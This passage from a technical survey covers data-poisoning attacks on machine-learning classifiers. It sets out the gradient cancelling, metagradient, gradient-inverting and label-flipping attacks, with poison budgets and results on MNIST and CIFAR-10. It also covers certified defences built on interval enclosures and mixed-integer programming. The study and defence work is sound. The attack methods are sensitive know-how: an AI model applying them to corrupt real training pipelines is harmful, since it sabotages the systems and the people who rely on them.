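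Lu and colleagues developed the KKT attack in another direction, into the gradient cancelling attack.

*Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies learners with constraints, such as traffic models that must keep a signal's green time within limits. The attacker slightly alters existing records instead of adding new ones. A constrained learner's solution, as a function of the data, can have kinks where no gradient exists, so the attack uses one-sided slopes instead. In each round, the attacker alters the record whose change brings the model closest to the target, then retrains the model.

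One test of the attack used an SVM that predicts lane changes from a vehicle's sideways speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The attacker wanted the two weights, originally −7.64 and −13.34, to be equal. Slight changes to four records were enough, while a gradient-based attack stopped early.

Wang and colleagues prove that the squared distance to an attainable target shrinks by at least a fixed factor in each round, a faster rate than (log n)/n. The proof assumes that this squared distance is a strongly convex function of the training data. An SVM generally violates this assumption, because moving a record whose margin stays above 1 leaves the model, and therefore the distance, unchanged, and a strongly convex function cannot be constant along a line segment. The proof also requires the learner to have a unique solution, which neural networks often lack.

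## Neural networks and the gradient cancelling attack

For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, the cancellation condition is necessary but not sufficient. If a target fails the condition, poisoning cannot produce it.

### What the last layer requires

In a typical image classifier, all the layers but the last turn an image into a list of features. The last layer computes one score per class as a weighted sum of those features. The softmax function turns the scores h into probabilities, p_k = e^(h_k)/Σe^(h_j), and training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability given to the correct label. With two classes, this is the logistic loss.

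Let V be the last layer's weights and u the weights of all the earlier layers. For one image, the gradient with respect to the weight in V linking feature i to class k is feature i's value times the error for class k. The error is p_k − 1 for the labelled class and p_k for every other class.

Lu and colleagues state in Theorem 4 that a target (V, u) is reachable if and only if some allowed poison cancels the gradients for both V and u. The poison must therefore at least cancel the gradient for V. The target fixes u, so the last layer is a linear classifier on the features, and any minimum ratio for such a classifier also applies to the network.

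The converse fails because the attacker of a network needs actual images that have the right features and also cancel the gradients of all the earlier layers. With a linear classifier, the attacker could place a poisoned input anywhere along a chosen line.

The condition on V also sets a minimum number of distinct poisoned points. Each image's gradient for V is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, so the attacker needs at least as many different poisoned images as the rank of the clean gradient matrix. With ten classes, that rank is at most nine, because each image's errors sum to zero.

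### The threshold with more than two classes

The two-class threshold is the clean push divided by the greatest outward pull of one point. With c classes, the clean push s is the inner product of V with the average clean gradient for V. A poisoned point's outward pull is the sum of p_k m_k over the wrong classes, where m_k is the score of the point's labelled class minus the score of wrong class k.

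If the label leads every wrong class by the same amount m, the pull is

(c − 1)m / (e^m + c − 1).

Setting the derivative to zero gives e^m(m − 1) = c − 1. At that m, the pull equals m − 1. Dividing both sides of the equation by e gives (m − 1)e^(m−1) = (c − 1)/e, so the greatest pull is W((c − 1)/e), where W is the Lambert function. Unequal leads cannot do better, because the pull is then a weighted average of the same expression evaluated at each m_k. The target is therefore out of reach unless

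ε ≥ τ(c) = max(s, 0) / W((c − 1)/e).

| Classes c | Lead m with the greatest pull | Greatest pull | Probability of the label at that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.28 | 78% |
| 10 | 2.10 | 1.10 | 48% |
| 200 | 4.15 | 3.15 | 24% |

With more classes, a single poisoned point can offset more of the clean data's gradient, so the proven minimum amount of poisoned data is lower for the same clean gradient. For ten classes, this minimum is about a quarter of τ(2), the value calculated with the two-class constant.

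Lu and colleagues nevertheless report τ(2) in their multi-class experiments, because they found it "much more indicative" of when the attack succeeds. A likely reason is that τ(c) comes from a single inner product, whereas the poison must cancel the gradient for every weight.

τ(2) is not a lower bound for more than two classes, as a small example shows. Suppose a linear model has ten inputs and ten classes, and the target copies each input to the score of the matching class. The clean data are 100 points, ten per class, each with −1 in its own class's input and 0 elsewhere. The clean push is 0.961, so τ(10) is 0.87 and τ(2) is 3.45. Ninety poisoned points, nine per class, cancel the whole gradient if each has 1.75 in its own class's input and 0 elsewhere, which is far fewer than the 345 that the two-class formula gives.

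### Why a vanishing gradient is not enough

If every weight in a network is zero, the features are also zero, so the gradient for V is zero. The gradient for the earlier layers is zero too, because it passes through V. If the classes are equally common, the gradient for any bias terms in the last layer also averages to zero. Under Lu and colleagues' definition, this network is therefore reachable without any poison, even though it guesses at random.

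Training may not return weights where the gradient of the loss is zero, because those weights may not be a minimum. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might give the input x the score abx. At a = b = 0, the gradient is zero on any data. But if the only training point is x = 1 with label +1, raising both weights slightly lowers the loss, so training moves away from zero.

Even if the target is a true minimum, training may end at another one. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, gives a different parameter vector for the same function. If the poison cancels the gradient at one of these vectors, it also cancels it at the other. If training ends at the swapped copy, the attacker still gets the intended classifier. But training may instead end at a minimum whose classifier does well on clean images.

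The cancellation condition does not depend on the order of the examples, but that order, like the random initial weights, affects which minimum training finds. In one set of MNIST experiments in *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), the attacker changed no images or labels and only chose which examples the learner saw first. By the fourth pass through the data, accuracy was lower than with normal training in all four versions of the attack, although the models continued to learn.

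### How gradient cancelling works

The attack first needs a target, which Lu and colleagues obtain by gradient-based parameter corruption. This method overwrites a trained model's parameters to lower its accuracy while limiting the size of the change. The limit was half the parameters' original size for the MNIST networks and the full size for logistic regression. A larger change does more damage but also raises the threshold. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest making several targets, discarding those whose thresholds exceed the budget, and running the attack on the rest. Of the targets that the attack nearly reaches, the attacker keeps the one that does the most damage on held-out data.

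In the second stage, as in the two-class experiments, the attack adjusts the pixels of randomly chosen clean images to minimise

½‖g_c + ε g_p‖²,

where g_c and g_p are the average clean and poisoned gradients at the target. In each round, the attack computes how a small change to each pixel would alter this quantity, moves the pixels downhill, and if necessary returns them to their allowed range. The problem is convex if the attacker varies only the proportions of a fixed collection of images, but it is generally not convex in the pixels, so the search can stall.

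### Results on images

Lu and colleagues retrained each model from the same random seed for every attack, so the comparison does not show how much the results vary with the seed. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points. The fully connected network has three layers, and the ResNets are deeper networks common in image recognition. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The proven minimum is τ(c), calculated from the reported τ(2).

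| Model | τ(2) | Proven minimum | Ratio 0.03 | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 1 | Ratio τ(2) | Overwriting the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 1.15 | 0.29 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 | 70.87 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.48 | 0.63 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 | 20.03 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.98 | 0.25 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 | 24.78 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.29 | 0.33 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 | 21.69 |
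| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 1.08 | 0.096 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 | 24.77 |

At a ratio of τ(2), the attack did nearly as much damage as overwriting the parameters, but it did much of that damage at far lower ratios too. At 0.03, all five targets are provably unreachable, yet the attack caused between 30% and 63% of the accuracy loss from overwriting. At 0.1, the first four targets are still unreachable, and the attack caused between 49% and 90% of that loss. These figures show no sharp transition like the one on the two-dimensional OR data. Below the threshold, the attacker cannot produce the target parameters, but many other parameter vectors are also harmful.

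Gradient cancelling was also much stronger than earlier attacks when there was little poison. On CIFAR-10, at a poisoning ratio of 0.03, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points. TGDA, an earlier attack from the same group that does not use a target model, lowered it by 5.54 points. At a ratio of 1 the gap was small, with a drop of 18.33 points for gradient cancelling and 17.21 for TGDA.

As with logistic regression, halving the target's parameters made the attack more harmful. For the fully connected network, it lowered τ(2) from 2.48 to 1.41 and raised the damage at a ratio of 0.03 from 6.10 to 9.29 points. For the convolutional network, the damage rose from 9.55 to 12.03 points.

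### Runs below the threshold

To test poisoning ratios below τ(2), Lu and colleagues fixed the ratio at 1 on MNIST and used targets with different amounts of corruption. When τ(2) was above 1, the total gradient at the target stopped shrinking before it reached zero, and the remaining gradient was larger for targets with higher τ(2). They take this to confirm the theory.

Not all of these failures follow from the theory. If τ(2) is between 1 and about 4, the proven minimum for ten classes is below 1, so suitable poison may exist at a ratio of 1, and the search may have failed to find it.

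Another of their experiments suggests that this does happen. They used models that TGDA had produced at a ratio of 1 as targets for gradient cancelling. The logistic regression model had lost 8.97 points of accuracy, and its τ(2) was 2.33. So if training had converged, a ratio of 1 was enough to produce a model that supposedly required more than twice as much poison. The proven minimum, about 0.59, is below 1 and therefore consistent with this result.

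TGDA's poison would then be a witness for this target at a ratio of 1. Gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by only 5.53 points at the same ratio, and came close to the target's 8.97 only at a ratio of 2.33. So τ(2) may predict how much poison gradient cancelling needs to reach the target better than it predicts how much is necessary to reach it at all.

### Poison that must be valid images

Most of the damage in the table came from poison whose pixels could take any value. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned MNIST images to the range of the clean data, the loss at a ratio of 0.03 fell from 6.10 to 3.25 points for the fully connected network and from 9.55 to 5.87 for the convolutional one. Even at a ratio of 1, clipping reduced the convolutional network's loss from 23.80 to 13.32 points.

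Freezing the earlier layers makes it easier to isolate how much this restriction weakens the attack. Many developers take a pre-trained feature extractor and train only a new last layer, which makes the training problem convex again. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied gradient cancelling to such models at a ratio of 0.03. The table shows the accuracy lost with unrestricted poison and with a penalty that kept each poisoned image close to a clean one.

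| Data for the last layer | Unrestricted poison | Poison kept close to clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Same data as in pre-training | 29.54 points | 2.50 points |
| A different data set | 39.35 points | 4.40 points |

Non-convex training cannot explain this difference, because only the last layer was trained. Either suitable images do not exist or the search has trouble finding them. Search difficulty accounts for at least part of the gap, since splitting the search into stages improved the attack. The staged version first finds poisoned features that would produce the target and then looks for natural-looking images with those features.

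### Differentiating through training

An attacker can also work without a target by computing how each poisoned pixel affects the final model's accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) compute this effect exactly in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, using metagradients. A metagradient is the gradient of some measure of the trained model, such as its loss on held-out images, with respect to a choice made before training, such as the pixels of the training images.

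Training is a sequence of updates, each of which computes new weights from the current weights and a batch of data. A poisoned pixel affects every update that uses its image and, through the weights, all later updates. To find the pixel's effect on the final loss, the calculation works backwards from that loss through the updates. At each step, it combines the effect of that step's weights on the final loss with the pixel's effect on those weights, and it adds up the results across all steps.

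Going backwards through training requires the weights from every step. Standard software also stores the intermediate results of every operation, which would take terabytes even for MNIST. REPLAY, the method of Engstrom and colleagues, saves the weights at only a few steps and reruns parts of training to recover the rest. By repeatedly halving the run, it can go back through 1,024 steps with about 20 saved states and 11 times as many training steps as a single run. Training has to be deterministic so that each rerun gives the same weights.

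At first, exact metagradients were of little use because ordinary training responds too erratically to small changes in the data. Engstrom and colleagues measured this by nudging the training images twice in the same random direction and checking whether each weight moved the same way both times. They then altered the network to make its response smoother, for example by averaging neighbouring values instead of taking their maximum, and by scaling down the final scores.

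Their attacker could replace 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%) and choose the replacements' labels and pixels, as long as every pixel stayed within the valid range. In each round, the attack trained a new network from random initial weights on reshuffled data, computed the metagradient of the loss on held-out images, and moved every poisoned pixel in the direction that increased this loss.

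The poison lowered test accuracy from 92% to 78%, which is worse than the 83% that a single-layer network reached on clean data. Under the same limits, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by less than one point. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the gap between this result and the larger drops gradient cancelling achieved earlier to the requirement that the images be valid. Replacing images instead of adding them probably matters little, since on the MNIST convolutional network it increased the accuracy drop from gradient cancelling only from 9.55 to 9.62 points.

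A real attacker cannot choose a smoother network for the victim. When Engstrom and colleagues put the same poisoned images into the training set of a standard network, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This drop was about ten points, compared with fourteen for the smoother network, which was trained with a different procedure.

The poisoned set found by the metagradient attack shows that a 2.5% budget of valid images is enough to reduce accuracy to 78%. Gradient cancelling did not achieve this with the same budget because of its choice of target or the difficulty of the search, not because of a limit on poisoning. A better attack might lower accuracy further, so the metagradient result is not a limit either.

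TGDA estimates the effect of a pixel with less computation by ignoring the steps of training and considering only the minimum at the end. Suppose a model has one weight, the loss has curvature 4 at its minimum, and changing a pixel raises the slope there by 0.2. The minimum then moves by about −0.2/4 = −0.05. With many weights, the curvature is an enormous matrix of second derivatives, and instead of dividing by it, we multiply by its inverse.

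Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, make this practical for larger networks by treating each layer separately and approximating its part of the matrix with two much smaller matrices. In their experiments, which included two AI-safety problems, this method consistently outperformed differentiating through a few training steps. Unlike exact metagradients, the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction, and they note that networks rarely reach an exact minimum.

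### Poison that steers the training steps

An attacker who can create new poison during training has much more power. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024), the attacker sees the current weights at every step and adds new poisoned images to the batch. The attacker cannot see the clean images in the batch but has similar ones.

At each step, the attacker picks a harmful gradient, for example one that would make the update increase the clean loss, and searches for images whose gradient is as close as possible to it. An exact match may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers and a network has far more weights. Bouaziz and colleagues nevertheless reduced networks to the accuracy of random guessing with as little as 1% poison. The attacker does not need the gradients to cancel at a fixed target, but does need to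 adapt the poison during training, which someone who contributes data once, before training begins, cannot do.

*Let the Neurons Die* also reports an attack that starts from harmful gradients and searches for matching images, but it adds the images to the training set before training starts. The title refers to units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every training example, its gradient is zero and training can no longer change its incoming weights. With 200 added samples, MNIST accuracy after five passes through the data was 10 points lower than with clean training, even though the learner shuffled the examples. Five passes is a short run, so longer training might still close the gap.

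## Training by gradient steps: enclosing every reachable parameter vector

The cancellation condition applies to a learner that has reached a minimum. Most real learners instead start from known weights, take a fixed number of gradient steps and stop. Each step multiplies the average gradient of a batch of training data by a step size and subtracts the result from the weights. The reachable models are the endpoints of all the training runs the attacker can cause, and they depend on the path as well as the data.

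Suppose a learner estimates the mean of 100 values by gradient descent. The values average 0, and an attacker may change up to ten of them by at most 1 each, so the poisoned average m lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The gradient at w is w − m, so each step of size 0.5 moves w halfway to m. Starting from 0, w reaches 0.875m after three steps, so the attacker can only move w to values between −0.0875 and 0.0875. Reaching 0.09 would require a fourth step.

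Three steps from a starting value of 1 give 0.125 + 0.875m, which lies between 0.0375 and 0.2125. The attacker can now reach 0.2 by raising ten values by 0.857 each, although no permitted data set has a mean of 0.2. A certificate based on the cancellation condition therefore does not cover a learner that stops early. The limits on the weights that Costa and colleagues compute for logistic regression do not cover it either, because they hold only for exact minimisers.

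The result also depends on the order of the data. If the three steps use three different batches of equal size, with averages m₁, m₂ and m₃, training from 0 ends at 0.125m₁ + 0.25m₂ + 0.5m₃. Changing a value in the last batch moves the result four times as far as the same change in the first, and with a step size of 1 the result depends only on the last batch.

### Carrying an interval through training

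A network has too many possible training runs to list. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, instead keep a lower and an upper limit for every weight and update both limits at each step. Their attacker may alter up to n training points, changing the features of each by at most one set amount and the label by at most another. The starting weights, the order of the data and the step size are fixed, and both limits begin at the starting weights. Each step then has three parts:

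1. For every point in the batch, find the range of its gradient when the weights lie anywhere within their current limits. Do this once for the clean point and once for every permitted alteration of it.
2. For each weight, add up the clean points' upper limits and the n largest increases that alterations could cause. Dividing by the batch size gives an upper limit on the average gradient. The lower limit works the same way.
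3. Lower the bottom limit of each weight by the step size times the upper gradient limit, and move the top limit by the step size times the lower gradient limit.

In the example that starts at 0, the first step gives limits of −0.05 and 0.05 for w. At the second step, the clean gradients sum to at most 100 × 0.05 = 5, and altering ten values adds at most 10, so the average gradient is at most 0.15. By symmetry, it is at least −0.15. The new upper limit for w is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.125. At the third step, the average gradient lies within ±0.225, and the upper limit rises to 0.2375.

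| Steps | Means the attacker can produce | Enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.05 | ±0.05 |
| 2 | ±0.075 | ±0.125 |
| 3 | ±0.0875 | ±0.2375 |
| 10 | ±0.0999 | ±5.67 |

After three steps, the enclosure certifies that a target of 0.3 is unreachable but leaves 0.2 undecided, although 0.2 is also unreachable. After four steps, the enclosure's upper limit is 0.41, so it no longer rules out 0.3 either.

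The enclosure widens because the third part combines the highest possible weight with the gradient at the lowest possible weight, and no single training run has both. In a real run, a high weight produces a gradient that pulls it back. With a step size of 0.5, this mismatch multiplies the existing width by 1.5 at every step, whereas real training halves it.

With many weights, the enclosure is looser for two further reasons. The n points that raise one weight the most are rarely the n that raise another the most, but the method lets the attacker use both sets at once. It also lets the attacker choose n new points in every batch. The certificates remain valid because these simplifications only enlarge the enclosure.

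The first part takes more work for a neural network. Interval arithmetic computes ranges layer by layer, forward to the scores and then backward to the gradients. For example, if a weight lies between −1 and 2 and its input between 1 and 3, their product lies between −3 and 6. Sosnin and colleagues also extend another method, CROWN, which encloses each unit's output between two straight lines. CROWN gives tighter ranges than interval arithmetic on deep networks but looser ones on some shallow, wide networks, so they compute both and keep the tighter range. Training with these bounds typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

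If the attacker can insert arbitrary points, a single point could have an arbitrarily large gradient, which would make the enclosure infinite. To keep it finite, the learner must clip every entry of each point's gradient to a fixed range. With a range of ±0.5, ten inserted points in a batch of 100 contribute at most 0.05 to the average gradient of any weight. The certificate covers only a learner that clips the same way.

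A target is certified unreachable if any of its weights lies outside its limits. For a network, this doesn't show that the target's behaviour is unreachable, because swapping hidden units changes the weights but not the behaviour, and the swapped copy may lie within the limits. Sosnin and colleagues therefore also bound the accuracy of every model in the enclosure. If all of them classify at least 80% of a test set correctly, the attacker cannot reach any target that does worse, or any swapped copy of it.

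### Where the bounds are useful

Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on records of household electricity use, using batches of 10,000. The bounds on its squared error remained informative in one setting where the attacker could alter every training point by a limited amount. More layers, more units and larger step sizes all loosened the bounds. Larger batches tightened them because the same n points made up a smaller share of each step.

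They also fine-tuned the last layer of a network that classifies retinal scans as normal or abnormal. Half of each batch of 6,000 scans showed drusen, a type of deposit missing from the earlier training, and only those scans could be poisoned. When about 500 scans could be changed by more than 0.02 per pixel, the certified accuracy fell below the network's accuracy before fine-tuning. With label flipping, this took about 600 flipped labels. In a third test, on a network that predicts steering angles from road images, the bounds worsened as more labels were altered and depended strongly on the size of each alteration.

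Sosnin and colleagues often needed larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual to get informative bounds, and the bounds are especially loose for the cross-entropy loss with more than two classes. On handwritten digits, after compressing each image to 32 features, they compared their method with Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote. The voting method certified higher accuracy at every number of flipped labels, but it used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while the enclosure took a few seconds.

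A later paper, *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026), uses the same kind of enclosure to bound a model's loss on individual examples as part of a guarantee about new data.

### Treating the whole run as one problem

A year later, *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) replaced the intervals with a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Every score, gradient and weight in the training run becomes a variable, and equations link each step to the next. Variables that can only be 0 or 1 record which points the attacker alters and which points have a hinge loss above zero. A solver then finds the smallest and largest final value of each weight. The encoding is exact for squared error and the hinge loss but not for cross-entropy, which includes the logistic loss.

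The test used an SVM with ten parameters, 128 training points in two interlocking half-moon shapes and 14 training steps. The attacker could flip one label. The table gives the total width of the ten intervals, with the computing time in brackets.

| Method | One step at a time | Whole run at once |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 (2 seconds) | not applicable |
| Linear approximation | 311.3 (66 seconds) | 207.7 (157 seconds) |
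| Exact constraints | 198.5 (290 seconds) | 15.3 (54 minutes) |

The exact enclosure is 22 times narrower than the interval enclosure but took nearly 1,500 times as long to compute. Exact constraints help much less if the solver handles one step at a time, because each new step then starts from a box that includes combinations of weights that no training run produces.

Sosnin and colleagues checked the result by retraining the model with every possible flip. For each weight, one flip produced the lowest value in the interval and another produced the highest, so no narrower box would be valid. But the attacker can produce at most 129 models, one for each flip and one with no flip, while the box contains infinitely many. So even though the box is as narrow as possible, a target inside it is almost certainly unreachable. The simplest exact test here is to train all 129 models and check whether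 the target is among them.

That test soon becomes impractical. With 100 training points, there are about 75 million ways to flip five labels. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, from the same group, encodes both the training run and the attacker's objective on test data. Any feasible solution is a working attack, and any upper bound the solver proves certifies that no attack can exceed it. If the objective were closeness to a target model, the same search could return a witness or a proof that the target is unreachable.

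So far, the method works only for small linear models. On a half-moon data set of 100 points, the solver proved within an hour that it had found the worst attack for up to five flipped labels. For six or more, it still gave valid bounds. The earlier methods certified 0% accuracy in all the paper's settings, which the paper attributes to the small data sets. In a regression experiment on 320 diabetes patients, the worst attack on 50 labels made the training loss oscillate instead of settling.

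For very wide networks, researchers have certified predictions without tracking the weights. As a network's layers grow wider, its training approaches that of a kernel learner with a fixed measure of similarity, called the neural tangent kernel. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses this to turn certification into a mixed-integer linear programme, mainly for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) obtains exact answers for flipped labels, and *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) extends the approach to voting ensembles. For a network of ordinary width, the kernel is only an approximation, so the answers may no longer be exact.

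### When data can imitate any gradient

The enclosures stay finite because the attacker's points have limited gradients. Some participants in distributed training face no such limit, since they send gradients instead of data. One might expect them to be far more powerful than someone who can only supply data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that in one important setting they are not. ("Byzantine" participants are ones that may behave in any way at all.)

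The setting is personalised federated learning. Each user keeps their own data and trains a local model, while a server maintains a global model that the users share. The system minimises the sum of the users' losses on their own data, plus a penalty for each user that grows with the distance between that user's local model and the global model. In each round, the server sends out the global model, and each user updates their local model and returns the gradient of the penalty. The server adds up these gradients and uses the sum to update the global model.

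A malicious user can send false gradients, or can invent data and then follow the training protocol. Under the theorem, false gradients that converge can bring the global model to a target if and only if invented data sets can bring it as close to that target as desired. The theorem assumes convex losses, a constant step size and a guarantee called local PAC* learning. Under this guarantee, a user who supplies enough honest data will, with high probability, get a local model as close as desired to the one that generated the data, whatever the other users do. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove the guarantee for linear and logistic regression, given inputs that are bounded and vary in every direction. The guarantee holds because the local loss is a sum over data points, so with enough data it outweighs the penalty.

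The proof first finds a local model that produces the required gradient, then finds data that produces that local model. Suppose each model has one weight, the penalty is the squared distance, and ten honest users have so much data that their local weights stay at 0. The malicious user wants a global weight of 1. At that weight, each honest user's penalty has gradient 2 × (1 − 0) = 2, so the malicious user must contribute −20 to cancel the total of 20. A local weight of 11 does this, since 2 × (1 − 11) = −20. The average of ten zeros and 11 is then 1, the global weight the malicious user wanted.

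The user now needs data that produce a local weight of 11. One way is to label enough ordinary inputs with the model that has this weight. In linear regression one point is enough, for the same reason as in ridge regression. At the weight 11, the penalty has a gradient of 20, and the point x = 20, y = 221 cancels it. With 100 honest users, the local weight would be 101 and the point x = 200, y = 20,201. The input grows in proportion to the number of users and the label grows with the square of that number, so an outlier filter could easily catch the point. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that the attacker can instead use inputs of bounded length, but then the number of points needed grows with the square of the number of users.

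The equivalence does not guarantee that either attack succeeds. If the penalty is the plain distance instead of its square, the length of each user's gradient is bounded. In the example, ten honest users pull the global weight toward 0 with ten times the force that the malicious user can exert, so neither false gradients nor false data can move it to 1. With the squared penalty, a single user can move the global model to any target.

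To show this, Farhadkhani and colleagues designed an attack that needs only the step sizes, the last two global models and the target. The attacker works out the other users' total gradient from the last change in the global model, then sends the gradient that would cancel it and move the model to the target. They prove that the attack converges to the target under the squared penalty if the loss is smooth and the step size is small enough.

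In the experiment, the target model labels each handwritten digit as the next one, so its accuracy is zero. The attacker faced ten honest users with 6,000 images each. The gradient attack succeeded against the squared penalty but failed against the plain distance. The data version also worked against the squared penalty, using 2,000 invented images against 60,000 honest ones. The attacker made these images, which need not look like digits, by projecting random images to points where the malicious local model assigns the labels equal probability, since such points carry the most information about the model's boundaries.

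Because of the equivalence, known limits on defences also apply to data poisoning. If F of N users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between the global model and the average of the honest users' models is less than F/(N − F) times the largest distance between two honest users' models. With one malicious user among 11, this limit is a tenth of the largest distance. If half the users are malicious, no such guarantee is possible.

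### When it cannot

Deep networks generally lack the learning guarantee, because reordering hidden units changes the weight vector but not the network's outputs, so data cannot identify a single weight vector. Farhadkhani and colleagues say their theory still applies to the last layer when the other layers are frozen, provided the attacker can create inputs that the frozen layers map to any chosen features.

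Bouaziz and colleagues compared attackers who send harmful gradients directly with attackers who must search, at each training step, for images that imitate those gradients. On CIFAR-10, attackers who sent gradients directly reduced a network to random guessing with 1% of the contributions, whether the learner used plain gradient steps or Adam, a common method that rescales the gradients. When the attackers used valid images instead, 1% poison made training diverge in three of four runs with plain steps. Against Adam, even 20% poison only slowed training and lowered the network's best accuracy from 67% to between 61% and 63%. The network took 17 to 34 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, instead of four.

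Bouaziz and colleagues attribute the failure to Adam's rescaling, but gradients sent directly did break Adam, so the imitation must also have been less accurate. The experiment doesn't show whether better images exist. Restricting the images weakened the attack further, with the most damage when pixels could take any value, less when images had to be valid, and the least when each image had to be almost identical to a real one.

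*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that arbitrary gradients can harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoned data can, even when the learner combines the contributions robustly. The weakness of existing poisoning attacks therefore does not fully explain the gap.

An attacker who can change only labels can produce even fewer gradients. In two-class logistic regression, flipping the label of an input x changes its gradient by x or −x, so someone who controls ten examples can produce at most 1,024 different total gradients at any step. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows how to choose among them without trying them all. The attacker scores each controlled example by how much flipping its label would turn the gradient in the desired direction, then flips as many of the highest-scoring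 ones as the budget allows. If the attacker is aiming for a target model, the desired direction is the one that moves the current weights toward the target's.

This choice is optimal for a single step, but repeating it at every step is not necessarily optimal for the whole run. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested only the version that aims to degrade the model. It lowered accuracy or made training unstable with as few as 5% of the labels flipped.

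## Forcing one wrong prediction instead of a whole model

A loan applicant who poisons a bank's training data needs only one wrong prediction, so any model that approves the loan will do. The target is then the set of all classifiers that give one chosen input the wrong label. The set is reachable if at least one member is, so its threshold is the lowest of its members' thresholds.

That threshold can be far below the one for a particular member. In the earlier logistic example with 100 clean points at −0.25, all labelled +1, reaching a weight of 1 takes 51 poisoned points. But any positive weight misclassifies −0.25, and one poisoned point at 26, labelled +1, makes the weight positive. At a weight of zero, the clean gradients total 12.5 and the poisoned gradient is −13, so the loss falls as the weight rises.

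The defender's task is harder because both the weights and the poison are now unknown. The defender has to search over target models or rule them all out together, for instance by enclosing every reachable model in a set whose members all label the input correctly.

### When the search is easy

For least-squares regression with altered labels, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, find the answer exactly without a search. The prediction for an input x is a weighted sum of the training labels, z₁y₁ + … + zₙyₙ. The weights are

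z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ,

where the rows of X are the training inputs. They do not depend on the labels, so each label change shifts the prediction by a fixed amount, whatever the other labels are. An attacker with k changes simply makes the k that shift the prediction furthest in the desired direction.

Suppose the training inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, with labels −1, −1, +1 and +1. The fitted weight is 0.6, so the prediction for x = 1 is also 0.6, which means class +1. Flipping the label of −2 or 2 lowers this prediction by 0.4, and flipping the label of −1 or 1 lowers it by 0.2. No single flip makes the prediction negative, but flipping the labels of both −2 and 2 brings it to −0.2. An attacker who wanted a weight of exactly −0.6 would need all four flips, and no set of flips gives a weight of −0.3.

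Very wide networks trained with squared error behave like kernel regression, whose predictions are also linear in the labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* shows how to compute the exact minimum number of label flips for such networks in polynomial time, on data sets as large as CIFAR-10. An earlier exact method could handle only a few hundred training points.

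### Changing labels for an unknown linear learner

Gupta and colleagues study an attacker who can change only labels and knows only that the victim uses some linear classifier. They define robustness r as the smallest number of label changes that lets some linear classifier fit every training label and give the chosen input the label the attacker wants. Equivalently, r is the fewest original training labels that a linear classifier can get wrong while giving the input that label, because the attacker can change exactly those labels.

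Deciding whether r is below a given number is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Gupta and colleagues prove this by turning another hard problem, vertex cover, into a poisoning problem. Vertex cover asks for the smallest set of nodes in a network that touches every link. The construction has three parts:

- Each node becomes a training input with a 1 in its own feature and the label −1.
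- Each link becomes an input with a 1 in the features of its two nodes and in one extra feature, and the label +1.
- The attacker's chosen input has a 1 only in the extra feature, and the wanted label is −1.

The extra feature's weight must then be negative. A link can keep its label only if at least one of its nodes has a positive weight, and that node's label must change. Changing the link's label instead doesn't reduce the total, since changing the label of one of its nodes also takes one change. The minimum number of changes is therefore the size of the smallest cover, which is two for a triangle.

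Gupta and colleagues allow a bias, but the published proof does not account for it. If every weight is 4 and the bias is −10, the nodes and the chosen input score −6 and the links score 2, so no label has to change, whatever the network. Adding more all-zero inputs labelled +1 than there are nodes repairs the proof, because a negative bias would then require changing the labels of all the added inputs.

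Computing r is hard, so Gupta and colleagues bound it from both sides. For the lower bound, they split the training set into parts, solve each part exactly by mixed-integer programming and add up the results. The total is a lower bound because a classifier's mistakes on the whole set are the sum of its mistakes on the parts. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the chosen input with the wanted label, train an ordinary classifier and count its mistakes on the original data. The table gives averages over test inputs for five of their 15 data sets. The last column shows how often a retrained model gave the wanted label after they made the changes that gave the upper bound.

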